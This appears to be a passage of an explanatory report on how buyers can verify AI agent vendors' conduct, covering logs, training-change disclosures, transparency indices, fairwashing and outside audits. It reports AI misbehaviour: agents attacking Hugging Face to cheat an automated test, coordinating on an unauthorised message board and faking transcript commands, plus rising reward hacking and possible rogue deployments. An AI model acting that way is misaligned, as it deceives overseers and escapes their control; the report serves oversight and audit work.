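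A company can reasonably save money by storing only some full conversations, but cost is a poor reason to leave actions out of the log. Suppose an agent makes a million tool calls a day and each entry takes two kilobytes. A year of entries would take 730 gigabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive. Keeping 200 kilobytes of text for every call as well would add 73 terabytes. Ojewale and colleagues point out that people would also need software to search so many entries. Vendors have sometimes charged extra for logs, and Korman recalls that a US senator publicly criticised Microsoft for this, calling audit logging an essential security feature.

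## What do vendors say about changes in training?

If the refund agent moved to a new model snapshot shortly before 3 March, the retailer needs to know what the developer changed in training. The developer might have changed the data, the post-training goals, the safety tuning or the rewards, and each could have affected the agent differently.

### Changes that matter to a buyer

New data can change what a model knows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists web pages up to May 2025, material from third parties and contractors, data from users who opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself. The Claude 4 card, published six months earlier, lists the same sources with web pages up to March 2025, according to extracts in the *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). A customer comparing the two descriptions would learn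 only that the newer model's web data runs two months later.

New training data can also change what a test score means. Anthropic originally wrote that it had trained Opus 4.5 on only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of reasoning puzzles. It later corrected this to say that the training puzzles came from both the public training set and the public test set. It also replaced its chart of scores on the public test set with one for puzzles it hadn't used in training.

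The goals of post-training affect how the model behaves towards customers. If the developer had begun to reward quick resolution of complaints, for example, the refund agent might have become more likely to grant refunds. System cards usually describe these goals too broadly to reveal such a change. Anthropic wanted Opus 4.5 to be a "helpful, honest, and harmless assistant". An unofficial summary of a later card, *Claude Mythos Preview*, describes post-training aligned with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. A buyer can't tell from the change in wording whether the goals also changed.

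Safety tuning is further training that makes a model refuse harmful requests or resist manipulation. The refund agent needs protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads, such as a customer's email telling it to pay another account. Anthropic used reinforcement learning to help Claude 4 recognise these attacks. The Claude 4 card also reports that, while investigating a safety problem, Anthropic found it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts. Anthropic didn't think this was the only cause, and it needed several changes to the safety training to fix the problem. This disclosure is useful because it identifies a specific fault in the training.

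Training rewards can make a reasoning trace less informative. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores each of the model's attempts at a task. If the score also depends on the reasoning, frank admissions may lower it, and the model may learn to leave them out. OpenAI cited this risk when it decided to hide raw reasoning.

Anthropic has accidentally exposed its models' chains of thought (CoT) to the reward function during training more than once, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. In the most recent case, a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of Claude Mythos's chains of thought. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number in Opus 4.6, mostly near the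 end of training, and a miscommunication had led to exposure in Opus 4. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after the earlier Opus 4.6 error.

Exposure makes a reassuring trace from Opus 4.6 weaker evidence, though it doesn't by itself show that these models learned to hide anything. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the 8 per cent figure, but it did so in a risk report on Mythos, where a customer using Opus 4.6 might never have looked.

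In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 system card clarifying that it had continued not to train on the chain of thought. A developer can sincerely intend to follow such a policy and still break it through a software error, so a buyer should ask how the developer checks what its reward functions have access to.

### What the Transparency Index measures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. Companies could earn one point on each of 100 indicators, of which 34 cover how the company built the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use.

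Each indicator comes with criteria and a sample answer. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 decisions, then settled the rest by discussion. The companies could respond before the scores became final, which raised the average by nearly 10 points.

The criteria can be strict. To earn the point for data processing methods, a company must disclose every method it uses to clean or select its training data. Anthropic wrote that it used several, "including deduplication and classification". It got no point, partly because "including" left open what other methods it used. But companies earn points for disclosure, not good practice, so Stanford CRFM would give a company the point for measures against model theft if the company stated that it had none.

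IBM scored 95, the highest total in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was 40.69. Several indicators bear on training changes:

| What the company disclosed | Companies that earned the point |
|---|---|
| A change log for the model | All 13 |
| A protocol for versions and retirement | AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Anthropic, Google, IBM, OpenAI, Writer |
| The capabilities it aimed for in post-training | AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta, Writer |
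| The measured effect of its post-training safety measures | Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |
| The size of the training data | Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta, Writer |
| The main sources of licensed data | IBM |
| The overlap between training data and test questions | None |

Even the lowest-scoring vendors earned the change-log point, so it won't help a buyer choose between them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose models run most commercial agents, all had a versioning protocol. None of the three earned the point for disclosing which capabilities they had targeted in post-training, although that information might explain a change in how an agent handles refunds.

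One indicator comes closer to a record of training changes. To meet it, a company must clearly describe what each training stage was meant to teach the model or how the stage updated the model. Only about half the companies earned the point. Anthropic earned only three points for how it built Claude 4, all for data acquisition, so it missed this one.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven companies that serve both businesses and consumers, and 22.5 for the two that serve mainly consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build it into their own products.

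Part of this gap could come from how the researchers collected information. All four business-facing companies prepared their own reports and could include unpublished facts, while the researchers had to compile reports for six of the other nine from public sources. Companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54, and the rest averaged 25. But this can't explain the whole gap, because Google, OpenAI and Meta also prepared their own reports and averaged only 36. The business-facing group is also small, and its scores are uneven. Amazon, one of the four, scored 39, two points below Google.

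### How much did transparency fall?

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the two editions measured different things. The 2025 edition kept only nine indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones, and adapted the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. In 2024, for instance, a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in very general terms.

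The set of companies also changed. The 2025 edition added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5 and pulled the overall average down. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of five or six points, compared with 17 for the overall average. Even this comparison uses different indicators for each year. Seven of the nine lost points, with the largest losses at Mistral (37) and Meta (29), while IBM gained 31 and Writer 16.

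Some companies did disclose less. In 2024, AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but in 2025 it gave no figure. Amazon had promised to tell customers about new versions of its Titan text models and give them time to switch, but in 2025 it wrote that it doesn't publicly disclose versioning protocols for its Nova models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 late.

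Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent in 2024. In July 2026, the index's website still listed the December 2025 edition as the latest. That edition covers Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, which their makers have since replaced, so a buyer shouldn't assume that the scores apply to current models.

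### Cards and change records

A model card typically summarises one model's design, intended uses and test results. A system card is usually longer and also covers safeguards and the decision to release the model. Even an excellent card of either kind may not explain how the new version's training differed from the old version's.

A change record would cover what changed, when, why, and how the model behaved before and after. For the retailer's case, a useful entry might look like this:

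| Item | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Release date | 24 February |
| Change | Added customer-service conversations to post-training |
| Purpose | Fewer unnecessary refusals |
| Rewards | No reward function could read the reasoning text |
| Same test, before and after | Of 500 refund claims that the model should have refused, the old version approved 15 and the new one 40 |
| Faults found later | None as of 20 March |

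The test result would give the retailer good reason to suspect the new version and to run the 3 March request on both.

The Opus 4.5 card meets only part of this standard. Its section on training data and process takes up three paragraphs in a document of more than 150 pages. They give the general sources of data, the broad aim of post-training and two kinds of reinforcement learning. The card gives much more evidence about behaviour. On a set of biology tasks, for example, Opus 4.5 did as well as or slightly better than Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Such comparisons can show that the new model behaves differently, but a reader would struggle to connect a difference to a particular change in training.

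The card's changelog entries for November and December 2025 record edits to the document, though a changelog is easy to mistake for a record of changes to the model. The edits include the valuable ARC-AGI-1 correction and a fix to the phrase "without or without". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has a similar changelog. In June, Anthropic corrected labels on several charts and changed British spellings to American ones. One entry does concern the product. It revises the description of the safeguards that had secretly limited Fable 5's help with AI development.

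Anthropic came closer to a real change record with Mythos Preview. *Reward Hacking*, another unofficial summary, describes how Anthropic compared the model before and after post-training. Cheating on tasks increased more than any other kind of misaligned behaviour, and Anthropic traced at least some of the effects to specific training data that had reinforced related behaviour. This analysis links a change in training to a measured change in behaviour, which is what the retailer needs. But Anthropic hadn't made Mythos Preview generally available, so most buyers couldn't use it.

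OpenAI has also disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models, but buyers still don't know which change in design or training caused the difference.

### The case for secrecy

Companies most readily cite competition as their reason for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google was more specific, arguing that rivals could work out its approach by combining the amount of computing power used with the model's size, its architecture and a summary of its training data. This concern is reasonable, because facts can reveal more in combination than they do separately.

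IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing how it built its model, so full disclosure is possible. But IBM probably risked less by disclosing. It estimated the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at 10 million dollars, and a company that has spent far more on a leading model has stronger reasons to guard its methods.

Google also cites security. An attacker who knew which websites supplied the training data could plant misleading text there, a tactic known as data poisoning. That is a good reason not to publish a detailed list of sources, but it doesn't justify withholding everything related to security. Wan and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google both disclosed enough about their measures against model theft to earn the point for that topic.

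Copyright suits give developers another reason to keep their training data secret. A publisher could use a list of training sources as evidence, and Anthropic has paid 1.5 billion dollars to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Wan and colleagues think such lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing their data. Buyers still have reason to ask about it, especially if they could face legal claims over what the model produces, even though developers understandably want to avoid being sued.

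When the researchers asked about licensed data, Anthropic made a different objection, that naming the sources "does not necessarily make the development more responsible". That may be true. The retailer needs to know whether something in the new training could have made the agent more likely to pay, and it doesn't need the sources' names for that.

These arguments are much weaker against the sample change record, which contains no dataset names, quantities, code or architectural details. The release date is already public for most models, and customers can measure changes in behaviour themselves if they can still run the old version. The purpose of a change might hint to rivals at the developer's plans, but the developer could share that line with customers in confidence. The developer has little reason to hide whether a reward function read the reasoning text. Anthropic, for example, published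 its 8 per cent figure without revealing how to build Mythos.

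## Which disclosures only look like visibility?

Suppose the retailer asks its vendor for the action log, the version history and a record of training changes. The vendor declines, but sends the reasoning trace for 3 March, its responsible-AI policy, an ISO certificate, a dashboard login and a link to the agent's published system prompt. All of these may be genuine, but the retailer still can't find out why the agent paid the wrong customer.

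A company can appear open by disclosing a great deal of material that outsiders can't use to check what it or its product did. Critics call this transparency-washing, by analogy with greenwashing. The term implies an intention to mislead, which outsiders can rarely prove. They can more easily establish what each document leaves out.

### Six substitutes for a record

| What the vendor offers | Documented example | What the buyer still can't tell |
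|---|---|---|
| An explanation in place of a record | Six of the 30 agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index, which showed summarised reasoning without detailed traces of tool use | Whether the agent did what the text describes |
| A policy in place of evidence that the vendor followed it | Anthropic's policy of not training on the chain of thought | Whether an error broke the policy, and for which models |
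| A certificate that doesn't cover the model | Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, announced in January 2025 | How a particular version behaves |
| A dashboard or report of events the vendor selected | Microsoft's log for Copilot Studio, which lacked four types of action in August 2025 | What happened that isn't on the list |
| A published prompt or code | The system prompts of xAI's chatbot Grok, public since May 2025 | Whether the running system uses that text |
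| An "open" model without its training data | OpenAI's gpt-oss | What the model learned from |

A policy can mislead even when the company intends to follow it, as when Anthropic accidentally exposed chains of thought to its reward functions. Allison-Hope and Wallace observe that companies often report on their programmes and practices, and argue that readers more often need to know the real risks and who is responsible for them. If the refund vendor's policy is to review large payments, the retailer should ask how many the vendor's staff reviewed last month and how many they stopped.

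Events a vendor chooses to report can still be informative. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence Report of September 2026 describes misuse the company disrupted, including a surveillance system in Mali that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards. Allison-Hope and Wallace value such reports for being specific. But Anthropic can only describe the cases it caught, so a reader can't work out how many it missed.

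xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after an unauthorised change had made the chatbot bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Publication lets outsiders spot a bad instruction, which is a real gain. They can't confirm that xAI's servers load the published file, or that no other software adds instructions later. A vendor could narrow this gap by putting a hash of the active prompt in every log entry, so that a buyer could compare it with the published version. The buyer would still depend on the vendor to log the right hash.

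A model's weights are useful, but without the training data, buyers can't check whether the developer trained the model on the questions later used to test it. A model released this way is more accurately called "open-weight" than "open", because "open" suggests that buyers get more than they do.

### What a certificate covers

SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 both involve an outside assessor, so they are stronger evidence than the vendor's own assurance, but neither covers whether a model gives good answers.

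SOC 2 is a report, not a certificate. An independent accountant examines a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months.

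The company's management writes the description of the system that the accountant examines, and the examination may not cover the model. If the refund vendor buys its model from another company, the report may use the "carve-out" method, which excludes that supplier's controls. The retailer would then learn who could log in to the vendor's servers and how the vendor approved changes to its own code, but not how the supplier approved a new snapshot. Even if the report included the supplier, an update could pass every approval step and still make an agent worse.

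A full SOC 2 Type 2 report is more informative than a badge on a website because the accountant lists the tests and any exceptions they found, which can include bad news about the vendor.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. The organisation chooses the scope and writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has adopted and explains why it left out others. The standard's controls include technical documentation and event logs, so a certified vendor should at least have considered what to record, but the certificate doesn't entitle a buyer to see those logs. Anthropic obtained its certificate more than a year before the faulty Claude Code update of March 2026, and a customer couldn't have used the certificate to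 discover the fault.

A buyer with either document should therefore check whether it names the product they are buying. For SOC 2, this means reading the system description, the period covered, the exceptions and the list of excluded suppliers; for ISO/IEC 42001, the scope and the statement of applicability. If the refund agent appears in none of these, the document covers some other part of the vendor's business.

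### Why people accept them

People sometimes respond more to the presence of a reason than to its content. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the favour was small, 60 per cent agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94 per cent if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93 per cent if the researcher gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

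Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tried the same idea with a mock nutrition app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They asked 30 people to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." A third saw real ones, which described how the app calculated calories and nutritional values.

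Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations. Nine of the ten given empty explanations agreed, as did all ten given real ones. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. Each group had only ten people, all with a background in IT, so these results can only suggest an effect.

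Explanations with real content can also lead people to trust a system more than they should. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied 1,626 people who judged beer reviews, judged book reviews or answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people scored 89 per cent without an explanation and 88 per cent with an explanation of the AI's top answer, which was not a significant difference. For the beer reviews and the admission questions, explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot.

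Visible reasoning from newer models seems to have a similar but smaller effect. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and judge 40 candidates. Each person decided, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro and decided again. For the last 20 candidates, people also saw a personality fit rating, which the researchers told them the AI didn't have.

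In those later rounds, people agreed with the AI 77.3 per cent of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3 per cent with brief reasoning and 81.7 per cent with extensive reasoning. The personality rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. The drop in benefit is modest, but this is the strongest of the recent studies because the researchers registered their plan in advance and included a group that saw no reasoning. The task was artificial, and experts might behave differently. Still, a clerk at the retailer who remembers a customer has this kind of private knowledge, and may give it less weight after reading the agent's confident account.

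Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave each of them eight hard science and maths problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. They saw one of five displays:

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
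|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The raw reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures support a milder conclusion. The raw trace made people accept more right answers without changing how often they accepted wrong ones, so on balance it helped. People accepted wrong answers least often when shown arguments for and against, but each percentage rests on only about 100 judgements, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

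In 56.5 per cent of cases, participants found the raw trace helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided argument scored 83.0 per cent, although a different model had written it afterwards. Participants preferred the account with the weakest connection to the original reasoning, which should worry anyone who chooses a transparency feature by asking users whether they like it.

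Readers also have trouble noticing when a step is missing from an AI's reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an AI's moral judgement of a scene, with reasoning that was either sound or contained a planted error. People reported an error in 69.0 per cent of cases with a contradiction and 66.3 per cent with an invented detail, but only 39.4 per cent with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5 per cent of cases where the reasoning was sound. A confident tone reduced the share of people who reported an error from 47.0 to 40.5 per cent.

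People who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Some may have thought the missing step was too obvious to mention. Everyone saw some reasoning, so the study can't show how reasoning itself affects trust. The result for missing steps still suggests why people accept substitutes. The retailer's packet of documents leaves out the log but contains no contradiction for anyone to catch.

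Explanations don't always persuade people, so a vendor can't count on a long one to reassure customers. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether Eurovision songs had won or lost, and found that those who saw bogus explanations tended to follow their own intuition. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which studied agents that act on explicit beliefs, goals and plans, found that full explanations reduced trust compared with none, possibly because they were too long or complex.

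Material that people can check seems to help. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises research in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while verifiable sources made them rely less on wrong ones. But someone still has to open the source, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can raise trust even when they offer only weak support.

### How an explanation can hide an unfair model

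*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) questions whether seeing inside a system lets people understand it and hold its makers to account. It lists ten limits of transparency, several of which apply closely to AI products. People may see one component without understanding how it works with the others, and the system may change after they look. Disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it. An organisation can also bury an important fact in a mass of other material. For example, an ordinary business customer might never have found the hidden restriction on Claude Fable 5 in its 319-page system card.

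A company can go further and choose an explanation because it hides something. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues define the term as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant "you would have received the loan if your income were twice as high" without mentioning that belonging to the favoured group would also have been enough.

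Aïvodji and colleagues showed how to produce such explanations automatically. They trained a model to predict from US census data who earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. It was unfair to women by this measure:

unfairness = |share of men with a favourable prediction − share of women with one|

They then searched for a short list of if-then rules that would imitate the model's decisions while looking fairer. Their program looks for lists with a low score on this formula:

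score = (1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × K

The error is the share of decisions on which the rules and the model differ, and K is the number of rules. The user sets β, the weight given to looking fair, and λ, the penalty for a long list. The program produces many lists, and a dishonest company could publish whichever suited it best.

The best list of rules matched 90.8 per cent of the model's decisions, but its unfairness was only 0.058, compared with 0.13 for the model. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important factor in the model and the least important in the list.

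For example, suppose a bank approves 150 of 500 men and 85 of 500 women, a gap of 13 percentage points. A set of rules offered as an explanation agrees with every decision, except that it would also approve 36 of the women the bank rejected. The rules match 96.4 per cent of the decisions, but the gap in their approvals is only 5.8 points. They understate the gap because the few decisions they get wrong are the 36 rejections that are evidence of unfairness.

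These laboratory demonstrations don't show that any company has done this. A later paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), found that a fairwashed explanation could also rationalise decisions about people it wasn't built for, and that the technique carried over from one model to another. The paper concluded that fairwashing would be difficult to detect in practice.

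This is a problem when the auditor has only the explanation. An auditor who also has the bank's full list of decisions and each applicant's gender can calculate the 13-point gap directly. Reasoning traces have a similar problem even when nobody cheats, because a model can leave the deciding factor out of its trace.

### When partial disclosure is honest

A vendor may withhold a record to protect other customers' privacy or its own trade secrets rather than to hide a fault, or it may never have kept the record. Every disclosure is partial, so treating each gap as deceit would rule out every vendor. To tell an honest partial disclosure from a misleading one, it helps to ask whether the vendor states the disclosure's limits, whether the disclosure could reveal a fault, and whether the vendor keeps disclosing when the news is bad.

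METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, stated the limits of its report on the Hugging Face attack. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains that METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She worked on the report, so her praise for its openness isn't independent, but readers know what is missing and can allow for it. A vendor could do the same with one line beside its reasoning panel: "This is a summary written by another model, and it may omit the reason for the action." If a vendor knows about this limit and still advertises the panel as proof of what the agent did, it is misleading its customers, even if it isn't breaking the law.

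Some claims are too vague to reveal a fault. Cotra argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. Claims about ordinary products can have the same problem. "Our agent reasons carefully about every refund" is compatible with any outcome. A more specific claim would be "Our agent queries the order database before every payment," because a buyer who could see the log could disprove it by finding a single payment without a query.

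The hardest test of a vendor's transparency is whether it reports bad news, and a buyer can judge that only over time. Allison-Hope and Wallace recommend that companies report on a regular schedule, with the same methods and categories each year. Regular reporting also makes gaps easier to notice. If a vendor publishes its agent's error rate every month and then stops in May, customers know to ask about May. OpenAI did well on this test when it reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Microsoft, by contrast, repaired Copilot's audit log and decided not to tell customers that earlier entries were incomplete.

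Two disclosures from the same company can differ in how much they reveal, so a buyer should judge each one separately. For example, as of 18 April, Claude Code's changelog still had no entry for the reasoning bug that Anthropic's postmortem explained in detail five days later.

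## Can outside auditors check what buyers may not see?

The developer of the refund agent's model may have fair reasons not to send its raw reasoning and training records to every customer. It could still show them to an outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement, and the auditor could publish a conclusion. Companies already share confidential records this way with financial auditors and prospective buyers. The retailer would then rely on the auditor's word instead of the developer's. Whether that is better depends on what the auditor saw, who paid for the audit and whether the auditor was free to publish bad news.

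### What each level of access can test

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditors' access into several kinds. With black-box access, the auditor can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers the model's code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

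Black-box tests can miss a lot. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so a failure that only a particular phrase triggers may never come up. They also can't examine the system's parts separately. If the refund agent rejects a fraudulent claim, they may not be able to tell whether the model recognised the fraud or a filter in front of it matched a keyword. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

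An auditor with the weights can search for failures more efficiently and study the calculations behind them. They can also retrain a copy to see whether the model still has harmful abilities that it normally doesn't show. But they can't tell from the weights how the developer produced them. The claim that "no reward function could read the reasoning text" is about training code, so an auditor can't check it with the weights alone.

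Applied to the refund agent, the levels look like this:

| What the auditor gets | A claim the auditor could test | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The agent refuses the fraudulent claims in a test set | How it handles rare cases, and which component refused |
| Logs and raw reasoning | The reasoning summaries match the raw text | Whether the logs are complete, and whether the raw text is faithful |
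| Weights | The model has no dormant ability of a specified kind | How the developer trained it |
| Staff, internal documents, training code and data | No reward function could read the reasoning text | How the finished product behaves |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit must at least include queries, because they produce evidence about the system being audited, while documents could describe a different version. The paper also claims that query results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That goes too far, since a service can change its model or divert some requests. But the paper's main point is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, and an auditor needs both queries and records to test whether the documents describe the product.

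Developers worry that giving auditors deeper access will leak their secrets. While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They describe an arrangement that lets auditors run any analysis they like on a model but not copy its weights. Auditors can also work on the developer's premises, on devices the developer monitors.

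### How much confidence an audit can give

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four assurance levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The costs are rough estimates, and the last column shows when they thought, as of January 2026, each level would be feasible.

| Level | Typical access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost | Feasible |
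|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks or a few months of queries, with raw reasoning and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| 2 | Months; samples of training logs and data, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
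| 3 | Years; weights, training data, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous; several audit teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

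They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 1, auditors largely rely on the company's own statements about what they can't test, so "an independent auditor found no problems" means much less than it would at level 3.

The retailer won't commission a $300,000 audit over a payment of 4,200 euros. It is more likely to read an audit someone else arranged, and it needs to know that audit's level to judge how far to rely on it. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors, like financial auditors, to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. A buyer could apply the same rule to its vendor.

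### Four companies, one month

METR tried out a company-wide assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI internally.

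METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust. Customers could not have reached this conclusion themselves, because they never see the models and safeguards involved.

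The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considers an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But each could redact its own confidential information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also withdraw without a public announcement, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then left.

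METR acknowledges that its need to stay on good terms with the companies affected its report. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies, but it stands by its conclusions. A comment beneath the summary describes the problem well: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." The report would do little to help a buyer choose between the four vendors, and METR didn't design it for that.

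### Six days at OpenAI

METR's next major investigation was into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

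The auditors received about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves.

OpenAI's first selection contained only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted in its drafts that this set had gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a much larger one. To test whether the new set was complete, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Such a check is useful whenever the company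 under investigation chooses the records.

The investigators could establish that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how an automated test would score them so that they could cheat on it. METR could infer this motive because it had the agents' raw reasoning as well as a record of their actions.

Some agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another. METR found clear evidence of this in 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. All the examples were small tests that were easy to spot, though METR can't rule out subtler ones. An action log kept by the harness is independent of the model only if the model can't tamper with the harness, so the vendor should write the log where the agent can't access it.

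The scope left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a thorough inquiry into such incidents would require investigators to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the investigators had interviews and most of the transcripts, but no access to the main model or the training data.

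There were also too many transcripts for three people to read, and many ran to millions of tokens. The team relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also supplied about 5 per cent of the attackers. These agents made mistakes that the team sometimes took a while to notice, and METR couldn't rule out that they had lied.

OpenAI could redact any unpublished information. It let METR quote no more than thirty passages of raw reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. It also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in its report, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. But the missing context could matter a great deal to an outsider who wants to know whether a change in training contributed to the attack.

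### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. But many outside tests examined only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, also points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model.

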